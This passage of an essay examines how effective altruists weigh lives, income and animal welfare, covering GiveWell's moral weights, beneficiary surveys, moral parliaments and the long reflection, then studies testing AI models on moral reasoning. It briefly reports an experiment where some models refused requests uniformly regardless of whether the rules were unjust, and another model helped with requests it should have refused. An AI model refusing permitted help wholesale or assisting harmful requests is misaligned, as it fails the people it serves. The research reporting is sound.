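GiveWell (2020) explains that the donors' answers looked most plausible to its staff, covered newborns and stillbirths, and were quick to collect. It also says that the weights should roughly match what donors expect and shouldn't change sharply from year to year. Those are sensible aims for an organisation that needs donors and wants charities to be able to plan, but they have nothing to do with whether the weights are correct.

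The memo says there is no objective right answer, and that the weights only need to be good enough at approximating what helps people most. The second claim seems to assume that there is something to approximate. In 2025 GiveWell still called its approach unsatisfactory because the approach had been built from separate projects without a clear rationale.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes a survey in which the research company IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty between May and September 2019, using two main kinds of question.

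In one survey question, the surveyor described an imaginary disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years, and a vaccine that would cut this to 15. On average, people said they would pay $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. Dividing these amounts by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives values of about $41,000 and $34,000 for preventing a death.

In a survey, people chose between two programmes for their community. The first might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the second saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. The surveyor then raised the number of families who would receive money from the second programme. About 54% of people eventually switched to it and 8% always chose it. The other 38% never chose it, even when it would have given out $10 million.

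With some further assumptions, answers to the vaccine questions implied that preventing a young child's death was worth as much as doubling 143 people's consumption for a year. The choices between programmes implied a figure of 318. Both figures are far above the 47 that GiveWell was using by August 2019.

But many people found the questions hard. Only about a third could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, and IDinsight based the vaccine results on the 62% who showed a basic grasp of the mathematics. One method implied that people over 40 had negative value. In a small pilot, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it, which implies a value per life one-fifteenth as large. Sinhababu's work on seabirds and number lines gives a reason to distrust such answers from anyone.

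GiveWell had more difficulty with the 38% of respondents who refused every trade. These respondents may have wanted to look good to the surveyor, or they may have meant it, and some spoke of the sanctity of life. GiveWell rightly concluded that their answer wasn't helpful for dividing up money, but that doesn't show that their moral view is false.

IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes 2025 pilots in Kenya and India in which surveyors checked people's understanding more carefully and gave them time to think. These changes didn't make the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents again refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers. Confusion about small probabilities can't easily explain these refusals, because the questions didn't involve any. The refusals look more like a moral conviction,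 though moral convictions can be wrong.

IDinsight thinks using these surveys might make GiveWell one of the most democratic private foundations in the world. The surveys did shift GiveWell's money towards saving children's lives, but 70 large donors had more say over how to value deaths at different ages than the 1,820 people interviewed. IDinsight also has a stake in the matter, since GiveWell pays it to run the surveys. *Beneficiary preferences* points out that nobody interviewed the children under five whose lives are at issue.

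In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell published forecasts with its grant for the pilots. It saw a 5% chance that the accompanying literature review would change its ratio of 116 to 1 by more than half, and a 15% chance that a new full survey would do so, if it funded one. These low probabilities could mean that GiveWell thinks the ratio is about right, or that it wouldn't give a surprising survey much weight.

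### When a weight changes the ranking

GiveWell illustrates how much these weights matter with a simplified comparison of a life-saving programme that scores 10 and an income programme that scores 6. A score of 1 means a programme does as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people. About a fifth of the life-saving programme's score comes from the higher incomes that healthier children tend to earn as adults.

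If we hold the value of a life fixed and multiply the value of extra consumption by *v*, the life-saving programme scores 8 + 2*v* and the income programme scores 6*v*. Both score 12 at *v* = 2, and the income programme scores higher when *v* is above 2.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) shows how much a philosophical disagreement could change the estimated value of saving a life. On deprivationism, death is bad because of the good life it takes away, so a small child loses a great deal. On the time-relative interest account, a small child loses less, because an infant has only weak psychological ties to the adult it would have become. The institute estimates that preventing a young child's death is worth 154 years of doubled consumption under deprivationism and 33 years under the time-relative interest account.

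| Source of the ratio | Child's death to doubled consumption | Life-saving programme | Income programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey in Ghana and Kenya (average of both methods) | 230:1 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Deprivationism | 154:1 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| GiveWell's example | 100:1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47:1 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Time-relative interest account | 33:1 | 14.1 | 18.2 |

The income programme does better in the last two rows, one of which uses the staff's own earlier judgement. The calculation is rough, because it treats every death as a child's and leaves the value of cash unchanged. But a funder can't choose between these programmes without at least implicitly judging how bad it is for a small child to die.

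Some of GiveWell's rankings hold up better when the measure of benefit changes. GiveWell has compared malaria nets with StrongMinds, a charity that provides therapy for depression, by how much each raises life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. Nets produced 70 point-years per $1,000 and StrongMinds 17. Nets therefore ranked higher without GiveWell's usual weights, although this doesn't show that life satisfaction is the right measure.

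### Moral parliaments

GiveWell's weights put all benefits on one scale, though they leave out the hens. A moral parliament keeps competing moral views separate. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to how likely you think it is to be right, and the views' delegates bargain and vote. Rethink Priorities has built an online tool based on this idea. Users divide the seats among several moral views and choose a rule for turning the delegates' preferences into a budget.

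The choice of rule can matter as much as the moral views. Suppose the fund's director has credences of 40%, 35% and 25% in three views, which value three programmes as follows:

| | View A (40%) | View B (35%) | View C (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Pandemic prevention | 10 | 5 | 1,000 |

If the director follows the most probable view, the nets win. If the director maximises expected value, pandemic prevention wins with about 256, against 60 for the hens and 53 for the nets, because its value under view C is so high. The Borda rule uses only rankings. The first choice under each view gets two points and the second gets one, and we multiply the points by the credences. The hens then win with 1.35 points, against 1.15 for the nets and 0.5 for pandemic prevention. The director could also divide the money in proportion to the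 credences, with 40% going to the nets, 35% to the hens and 25% to pandemic prevention.

Adding another programme can also change the winner. Suppose vitamin A supplements rank just below the nets on every view. Under the Borda rule, first choices now get three points, second choices two and third choices one. The nets win with 2.15 points and the hens drop to second with 1.95, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

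The same things happen with the real tool. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* reports that, under one set of moral views and factual assumptions, at least 75% of the money could go to any one of three causes, depending on the rule: global health, animals or preventing global catastrophes. Under the Borda rule, adding one project to reduce the worst methods of pest control substantially changed the results.

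So a director who uses a moral parliament still has to make a disputed philosophical choice. The parliament is probably most useful for finding programmes that do well under several rules, or for showing that none do.

### How strong is philosophical evidence?

*We should be more uncertain* argues that philosophical evidence is too weak to support confidence in any one cause. Nearly every argument in this area has a counterargument, and people often agree on a theory's strengths and weaknesses but disagree about how much each one matters. For instance, in a 2013 thesis, Nick Beckstead tested five views about the value of creating new people on a dozen cases. The view he favoured did best, but all five gave some counterintuitive results.

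The article also compares many disputes in moral philosophy to a hypothetical dispute among biologists over ten rival theories of the origin of life. The biologists have disagreed for decades, don't agree on how to test the theories, and have careers that depend on their favourites. An outsider shouldn't have much more than 10% confidence in any one theory, and certainly not more than 50%. Effective altruists are often sceptical of a single randomised trial, so it would be odd for them to be more confident in a single clever argument.

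That seems right about confidence, but it doesn't settle what we should do. It can be reasonable to act on a view with a 40% chance of being right if the alternatives are less likely or much more is at stake if it is right. The article treats its argument as a reason to spread money across causes. But how to act when we are unsure which moral view is right is another philosophical question, and we have no better evidence for answering it. The article's doubts don't extend to everything evaluators do, because it insists that some comparisons are easy, such as saving 100 lives rather than ten.

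In a comment on Birnbaum's *Effective Altruism and Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), David Mathers points out that nobody has a good method for deciding how much weight to give general principles against judgements about cases. He worries that the effective altruism movement is at an extreme in favouring principles. Work on infinite populations has shown that some principles that seem beyond doubt contradict each other. At least one of them must be false, so a principle can seem obvious and still be wrong, just as a judgement about a case can.

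### Questions raised

*Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, a 2026 blog post, confidently defends how the movement forms its beliefs, which effective altruists call its "epistemics". Its author works at Forethought, a research organisation close to the movement. The post credits effective altruists with warning early about pandemics and powerful AI, and with taking the suffering of farmed and wild animals seriously when few others did.

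The warning about AI is the best of these examples. Few politicians discussed dangers from advanced AI when effective altruists began funding research on them. In 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration that such systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Effective altruists seem to have recognized an important question before most people did.

Pandemics are a weaker example. The post says effective altruists were among the only people thinking seriously about preparing for them. But the World Health Organization and many governments had plans for a flu pandemic years before Covid-19, even if they didn't follow them well.

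Both of these were also mainly predictions about facts. Someone could have foreseen Covid-19 and still been wrong about how much people in the distant future matter. The post's moral example is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority. It argues that members accepted this unpopular idea because the arguments for it were good. One reader called this backwards because longtermism is a commitment about values, so treating it as a success assumes it is correct.

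Concern for wild animals has the same problem. It is good evidence that effective altruists notice neglected questions, but we can't yet tell whether their answer is right.

A list of successes also leaves out the questions that members missed or dropped. Fodor's examples of capitalism and religion belong among these omissions, and they are hard to evaluate too, because we don't know whether more attention to them would have done any good.

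### Answers given

The movement has a fairly good record of correcting its answers about facts. GiveWell has re-examined vitamin A supplements and now estimates that they lower the risk of death by 1% to 11%. It still thinks its latest grant for them does 25 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. GiveDirectly (2024), a charity that gives cash to poor households, says GiveWell raised its estimate of what cash achieves without changing its list of top charities. GiveWell admitted an error in both cases, though neither correction overturned a recommendation.

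Effective altruists have also changed their practical advice. They once urged many graduates to take highly paid jobs and donate the money. Lim notes that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later said that only a small proportion of people should do this, and warned against careers that directly cause significant harm, even for the greater good.

William MacAskill estimates that donations from members have saved more than 300,000 lives, according to the 2026 post. If that is even roughly right, it is a great achievement on almost any moral view. But hardly anybody disputes that saving a child from malaria is good, so the estimate is evidence that the movement is good at finding effective ways to do things most people already agree are worth doing.

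We can see that answers to the open moral questions have changed, but not whether they have improved. GiveWell's weight for a young child's death more than doubled between early 2019 and 2020. If the current figure is about right, GiveWell undervalued children's lives for years, but if the old one was better, it has undervalued programmes that raise incomes since the change.

### Reviewers, funders and deference

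Outsiders have reviewed some of this reasoning. The Happier Lives Institute examined the framework that Open Philanthropy used to compare extending lives with raising incomes, and found it substantially unclear which philosophical positions the framework relied on. The institute has its own view to promote, because it rates charities by their effect on reported happiness, but readers can check this criticism without sharing that view. GiveWell has also paid outsiders prizes for finding faults in its analyses.

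Such reviews are good at exposing hidden assumptions and factual errors. They can't certify a moral weight, for the same reason that GiveWell can't.

Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence than it looks. Open Philanthropy aligned its weights for deaths at different ages with GiveWell's, so their agreement on how to value a newborn's life doesn't reflect two independent judgements.

Individual members defer too. The 2026 post says to treat a claim that Toby Ord or MacAskill makes in a talk as an expert's considered view. It also says that crowds tend to be wiser than individuals. Both could be true, but the more the crowd defers to these two philosophers, the less evidence its agreement adds beyond their own opinions. *Disciplined iconoclasm* argues nearly the opposite, that when effective altruists go wrong, they are usually too ready to reject expert consensus. The two faults can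 easily coexist if members trust their own leading thinkers much more than outside specialists.

Much of the money also comes from very few people. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would give $1 billion that year instead of the $175 million it had planned. Most of its funds come from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The new allocation is twice GiveWell's target for 2026, which was to make at least $500 million in grants from all its donors. Coefficient Giving describes the increase as a one-off.

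Dependence on a few funders could discourage criticism. In *Democratising Risk*, a researcher says that they and their co-author lost friends, collaborators and mentors over a paper criticising the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). People around them disagreed about whether the paper should be published and whether funders would stop supporting the two researchers and their institutions. This doesn't show that any funder would have punished them, but fear of losing funding could be enough to stop others from publishing criticism.

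Effective altruists learnt of another danger in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance partly to earn money to donate, and FTX's charitable fund had promised well over $100 million to projects on the long-term future. Charities that had relied on the fund lost their income, and some worried that they would have to return money they had already spent. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

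The 2026 post replies that nearly everyone was fooled, including the financial markets, and that effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried as soon as they knew. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that they should have detected the fraud. But *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about his conduct years earlier, so some of them had information that most investors lacked. They had also held him up as a model for others. Skill at estimating the effects of malaria nets does not guarantee that a community will judge its own benefactors well.

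### The long reflection

Some philosophers close to the movement propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would put off irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, until it had worked out what is valuable. This period would begin once we had reduced the risk of extinction to an acceptable level. Suggestions for how long it should last vary widely. According to a summary quoted by Hanson (2021) in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Toby Ord suggests centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million.

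If one group settled the galaxy with the wrong values, the mistake might be permanent. Delaying settlement by a few centuries would use only a tiny fraction of the time available. Any gain in moral reliability would therefore be very valuable.

It is much less clear that there would be a gain. Philosophers didn't converge on a moral theory between the two PhilPapers surveys, and simulated thinkers who followed reflective equilibrium often reached different positions. The surveys were only eleven years apart, far short of a million years, and a richer and safer society might reason much better than ours does. But more time helps only if reflection tends towards the truth, and nobody has shown that it does.

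*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress during a long reflection could undermine both our rationality and our capacity for moral progress. Elizabeth Anderson's history of slavery gives this some support, because people learnt a lot from seeing what happened after emancipation, and a society that avoided big changes would have fewer such lessons. Supporters of a long reflection could reply that they only want to postpone irreversible changes, and that people could still experiment with reversible ones.

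Somebody would also have to enforce the delay, because a single group that left to settle another star system would end it for everyone. Stopping such groups would probably take a very powerful world authority. An authority that lasted for centuries might impose its own values, which is what the long reflection is meant to prevent. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review of MacAskill's work on how values become permanent, objects that he and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. It adds that most of his examples of long-lasting values came from conquest.

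The economist Robin Hanson calls the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea". *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggests that his disagreement with the proposal's supporters is partly about values, because Hanson is willing to accept a future that contains little of what people care about now. If so, they would have to settle part of the moral question before they could agree whether to stop and think about it.

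## Tests of AI systems on moral questions

Researchers can't repeat centuries of moral reflection to see whether they would lead to the same conclusions. Studies of committees have a smaller version of this problem, because people who have discussed a case can't discuss it again as if for the first time. AI language models can start afresh every time, so researchers can put a moral question to the same model thousands of times and change one detail between runs. These models learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and further training turns them into assistants that answer questions. Researchers can also test a model's general reasoning on mathematics or forecasting, where they can check the answers.

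### Asking thousands of times

The philosopher Seth Lazar describes several experiments of this kind in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute. In one, he and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a larger amount of the same thing. A ladder might run from curing ten people of a disease to curing ten million. Each model chose between every statement in a ladder and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, making 420,000 choices in total. A model should choose curing 10,000 people over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses curing 1,000 over that alternative.

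The best models scored between 70% and 80%. GLM 4.5 Base, which hasn't had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scored 10%. (Lazar describes the score as the share of cases that break the expected order, but he treats higher scores as better, so it is presumably the share that follow it.) Some of the failures may be due to chance, since 20 repetitions give only a rough estimate of how often a model prefers one statement. But the models did worse on subjects further from their assistant training. If that pattern holds, their answers to unusual moral questions may be the least coherent.

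In another experiment, Lazar's group had models list the morally relevant facts in 1,000 short stories. The lists hardly changed when the group added irrelevant details or surrounded the stories with unrelated chat. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Lazar's group borrowed some of its distractions from that study. Both results may be right, because a model could pick out the same facts each time and still weigh them differently. If 30% of a model's yes-or-no verdicts flipped, the consistency bound would limit its average accuracy to 85%.

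A third experiment varied whether a rule deserved to be obeyed. Users asked for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In control cases, the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, while Grok helped with many requests that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the cases better. The researchers had to decide which rules were unjust, so they could use only cases that seemed clear to them.

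### Marking the reasoning

Lazar looks for responses that are well reasoned and fall within a socially acceptable range, without assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. *MoReBench* (2025), a larger test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, also scores the reasoning rather than the verdict.

Chiu's team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for judging responses to 1,000 cases. In one case, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user wonders whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each case has at least 20 criteria, with weights from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental. Another AI model marks each response, which scores 100 if it meets every criterion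 with a positive weight and none with a negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

The team tested 14 models, all from 2025, on 500 of the cases. The models included versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

| Category | What good reasoning does | Average share of criteria satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finds the relevant considerations and assumptions | 53% | 32–69% |
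| Clear process | Sets out its steps and supports them | 54% | 32–71% |
| Logical process | Explains how to weigh the considerations against each other | 48% | 27–65% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifies the options and what they would lead to | 50% | 27–71% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 81% | 72–86% |

The high score for harmlessness is less impressive than it looks, because a model can avoid giving bad advice by giving very little advice.

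These figures are for the models' "thinking traces", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Some companies hide this reasoning, so the team usually had only summaries for their models. That may have affected the results a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last for logical process, but it came first when Zhu and Lazar scored the final answers of 13 models.

Scores on the test had almost no relationship with four popular measures of general ability, including tests of mathematics and coding. The correlations ran from −0.25 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, 14 models are too few to show that moral reasoning is a separate skill, since a measured correlation of 0.22 in a sample that small is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. Small models often scored higher than larger ones from the same family. Chiu and colleagues suspect this is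 because small models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion.

Zhu and Lazar argue that the test understates what models can do. They asked models to write criteria for each case, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of the content of the philosophers' lists, while the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68–72%. But four much smaller models covered 81–86%, so it seems almost any recent model can produce a long list of relevant considerations.

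The models also listed many points that the philosophers left out, more than twice as many as the philosophers listed and the models left out. About four fifths of that surplus concerned framing the problem, giving practical advice and admitting uncertainty. The two sides were about even on consequences, harms and benefits.

Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the test's instructions allowed. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score from 71 to 89. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, although both models were also taking the test. More general criteria are also easier to meet. Under the new criteria, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test no longer distinguishes a small model from one of the best of its time.

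Chiu's team also tested the criteria on high-quality arguments written by human experts. For 30 cases, one group argued for one course of action and a second group argued for the other. The two sets of arguments scored 53 and 55 out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team wanted this result because it shows that the criteria don't favour either side. But if each dilemma has one right answer, half of the arguments reached the wrong answer and still scored about as well as the others.

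So a high score is a reason to expect a model to raise the relevant considerations and organise them well. If the fund's director asked such a model how to divide the $10 million, the answer might well be more thorough than a staff memo, but the score would give the director no reason to believe the model's figure for how much a hen counts.

Each case in a companion set of 150 specifies which moral theory models should reason from. The models averaged 66% for Kant's ethics and 65% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. The director could have a model argue for each view in a moral parliament, but some views would be represented better than others.

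### Choosing a reasoner by its record elsewhere

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to choose between reasoners without marking their moral answers. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, describes the plan:

1. Build several superintelligent AI systems with different rules of reasoning. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases and another on general principles. One might prefer simple theories and another a close fit with the data.
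2. Test them on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Put the uncheckable questions to the systems that did best.

This is close to Sinhababu's idea of judging a mental process by its record on non-moral questions. The advantage of using AI is that people can design the processes and compare them under identical conditions.

The plan works only if skill at checkable questions carries over to moral ones. Suppose ten systems have an average accuracy of 55% on moral questions, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If accuracy on checkable questions correlated perfectly with accuracy on moral ones, the system with the best record on checkable questions would be right about 63% of the time on moral questions. With a correlation of 0.5, that figure falls to 59%, and with no correlation it is 55%, the same as picking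 a system at random. With a correlation of −0.5, it is 51%, below the 53% that the fund's director needed. The 55% average is an assumption, and nobody can measure the real correlation without a list of correct moral answers.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason may differ between the two kinds of question, but says the plan is about as close as we can get. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader replied that we could also ask whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Another commenter, apparently Bentham's Bulldog, suggested adding uncheckable questions whose answers we are already confident about. The first reader said this leaves open how we decide which answers count as right.

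Adding settled moral questions to a test, such as whether slavery is wrong, would help weed out terrible reasoners. But the accepted answers are in a model's training text, so it could get them right from memory. Researchers could in principle run a backtest without hindsight by training a model only on text written before 1700 and asking it about slavery, though they would have far less text to train it on.

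Shulman has mostly discussed questions of fact. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, his main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when trusted AI advisers might have persuaded governments to spend more on vaccines and test them sooner. An adviser on factual questions builds up a record that people can check. Shulman also pointed out that people might doubt a chatbot that recommended regulation that favoured its maker. Moral advice could be biased too, and events might never expose the bias.

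### Starting intuitions

As with reflective equilibrium, even perfect reasoning could go wrong if it started from the wrong moral intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this, but hopes that very capable systems would have better intuitions than people. For example, people neglect the size of a problem partly because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't have that weakness.

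That is plausible for errors about numbers, which also show up on questions with known answers, but less so for errors about whose suffering matters. Bentham's Bulldog notes that models seem to pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that their answers already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. They would presumably pick up common attitudes to hens too. If people undervalue hens, a model could learn the same mistake and still have an excellent record in physics.

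Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that the world could ever build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One argument for optimism is that humans have learnt some philosophical truths even though evolution selected them for reproducing, not for doing philosophy. Developers could aim directly for AI that does philosophy well, but they would need a way to tell when they were getting closer.

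### Does morality form a system?

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) gives a deeper reason to doubt that skill carries over. Truths about the physical world support one another. If you know that a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross, and you know enough about where it isn't, you can work out where it is. An AI system could in principle fill gaps in its training text in the same way. It could also spot falsehoods, because they would eventually clash with something it had good reason to accept.

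Queloz argues that moral truths may not fit together like this. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, which often conflict and in many cases have no common unit for trading one against another. Honesty may require you to tell a friend a painful truth while kindness requires you to keep quiet. On the pluralist view both demands can be real, whereas a contradiction in geography shows that somebody has made a mistake. The consistency bound would then apply only to verdicts about what to do overall, not to claims about what each value demands.

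If Queloz is right, nobody can deduce how much a hen counts morally from settled truths about promises and malaria. Shulman's plan might even select the wrong AI system. A preference for simple, unified theories often works well in physics, so systems with that preference could easily score highest on the tests. But the philosophers David Wiggins and Bernard Williams, whom Queloz quotes, thought that looking for the simplest theory in ethics was "nearly meaningless".

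Utilitarians would reject this argument because they think there is only one basic value, so whether the plan could work depends partly on a question that philosophers still dispute. Even if pluralism is true, machines could still make good moral judgements. Queloz allows that people can have good reasons to put one value first in a particular situation, even without a common unit for comparing values, and a model might learn to do this from examples. But it couldn't confirm its answers by deducing them from other moral truths. Queloz concludes that people have to do more of this deliberation themselves.

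*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead blames how engineers design AI systems, not ethics. It argues that current systems have trouble recombining what they have learnt in any subject. That is hard to reconcile with how good they have become at mathematics, which consists largely of combining known truths in new ways.

### Letting each generation grade the next

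In the essay's second proposal, human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce systems that reason slightly better than the philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on.

This "escalating ladder" assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. That is true of many skills, and most readers of a great philosopher could not have written the book. But one of Forethought's readers asked why we should believe it about philosophy in general. The blog post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI philosophy with early image generators, which often drew people with six fingers. Anyone could see that mistake, so developers could quickly tell whether they were fixing it, but philosophical arguments have no such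 easy check.

Graders may therefore reward arguments that merely look good. A slight bias toward confident or elegant writing in the first generation could grow with each round, because each new grader would have learnt from the previous grader's marks.

Better reasoning may not favour any one conclusion either. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian philosopher might be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian. The equal scores for opposite conclusions in *MoReBench* are consistent with this possibility. A ladder built on such criteria could produce increasingly skilful arguments for opposite conclusions.

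Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting them where they converge. But developers train them on much the same human writing, so they can share its mistakes. Asking one model the same question 10,000 times gives a precise estimate of what that model tends to say, but the answers are not independent opinions. In Zhu and Lazar's study, even very small models listed most of the considerations that the philosophers had, which could mean that the models all recognised what matters or that they all learnt the same list.

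Agreement between systems trained on writings from different cultures and centuries would be more convincing, especially if they agreed on something that few of the writers believed.

A competition now under way will give some evidence about whether philosophers can recognise good AI philosophy. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley invited people to submit essays on any philosophical topic, written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced them. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the winners at the end of January 2027. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney. A brilliant winning essay would show that AI can produce philosophy that experts admire, but not that its conclusion was true. The results would be more informative for the ladder if the judges marked the essays separately and published all their marks. If a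 dozen leading philosophers disagreed widely about which essays were good, the first round of grading would already be unreliable.
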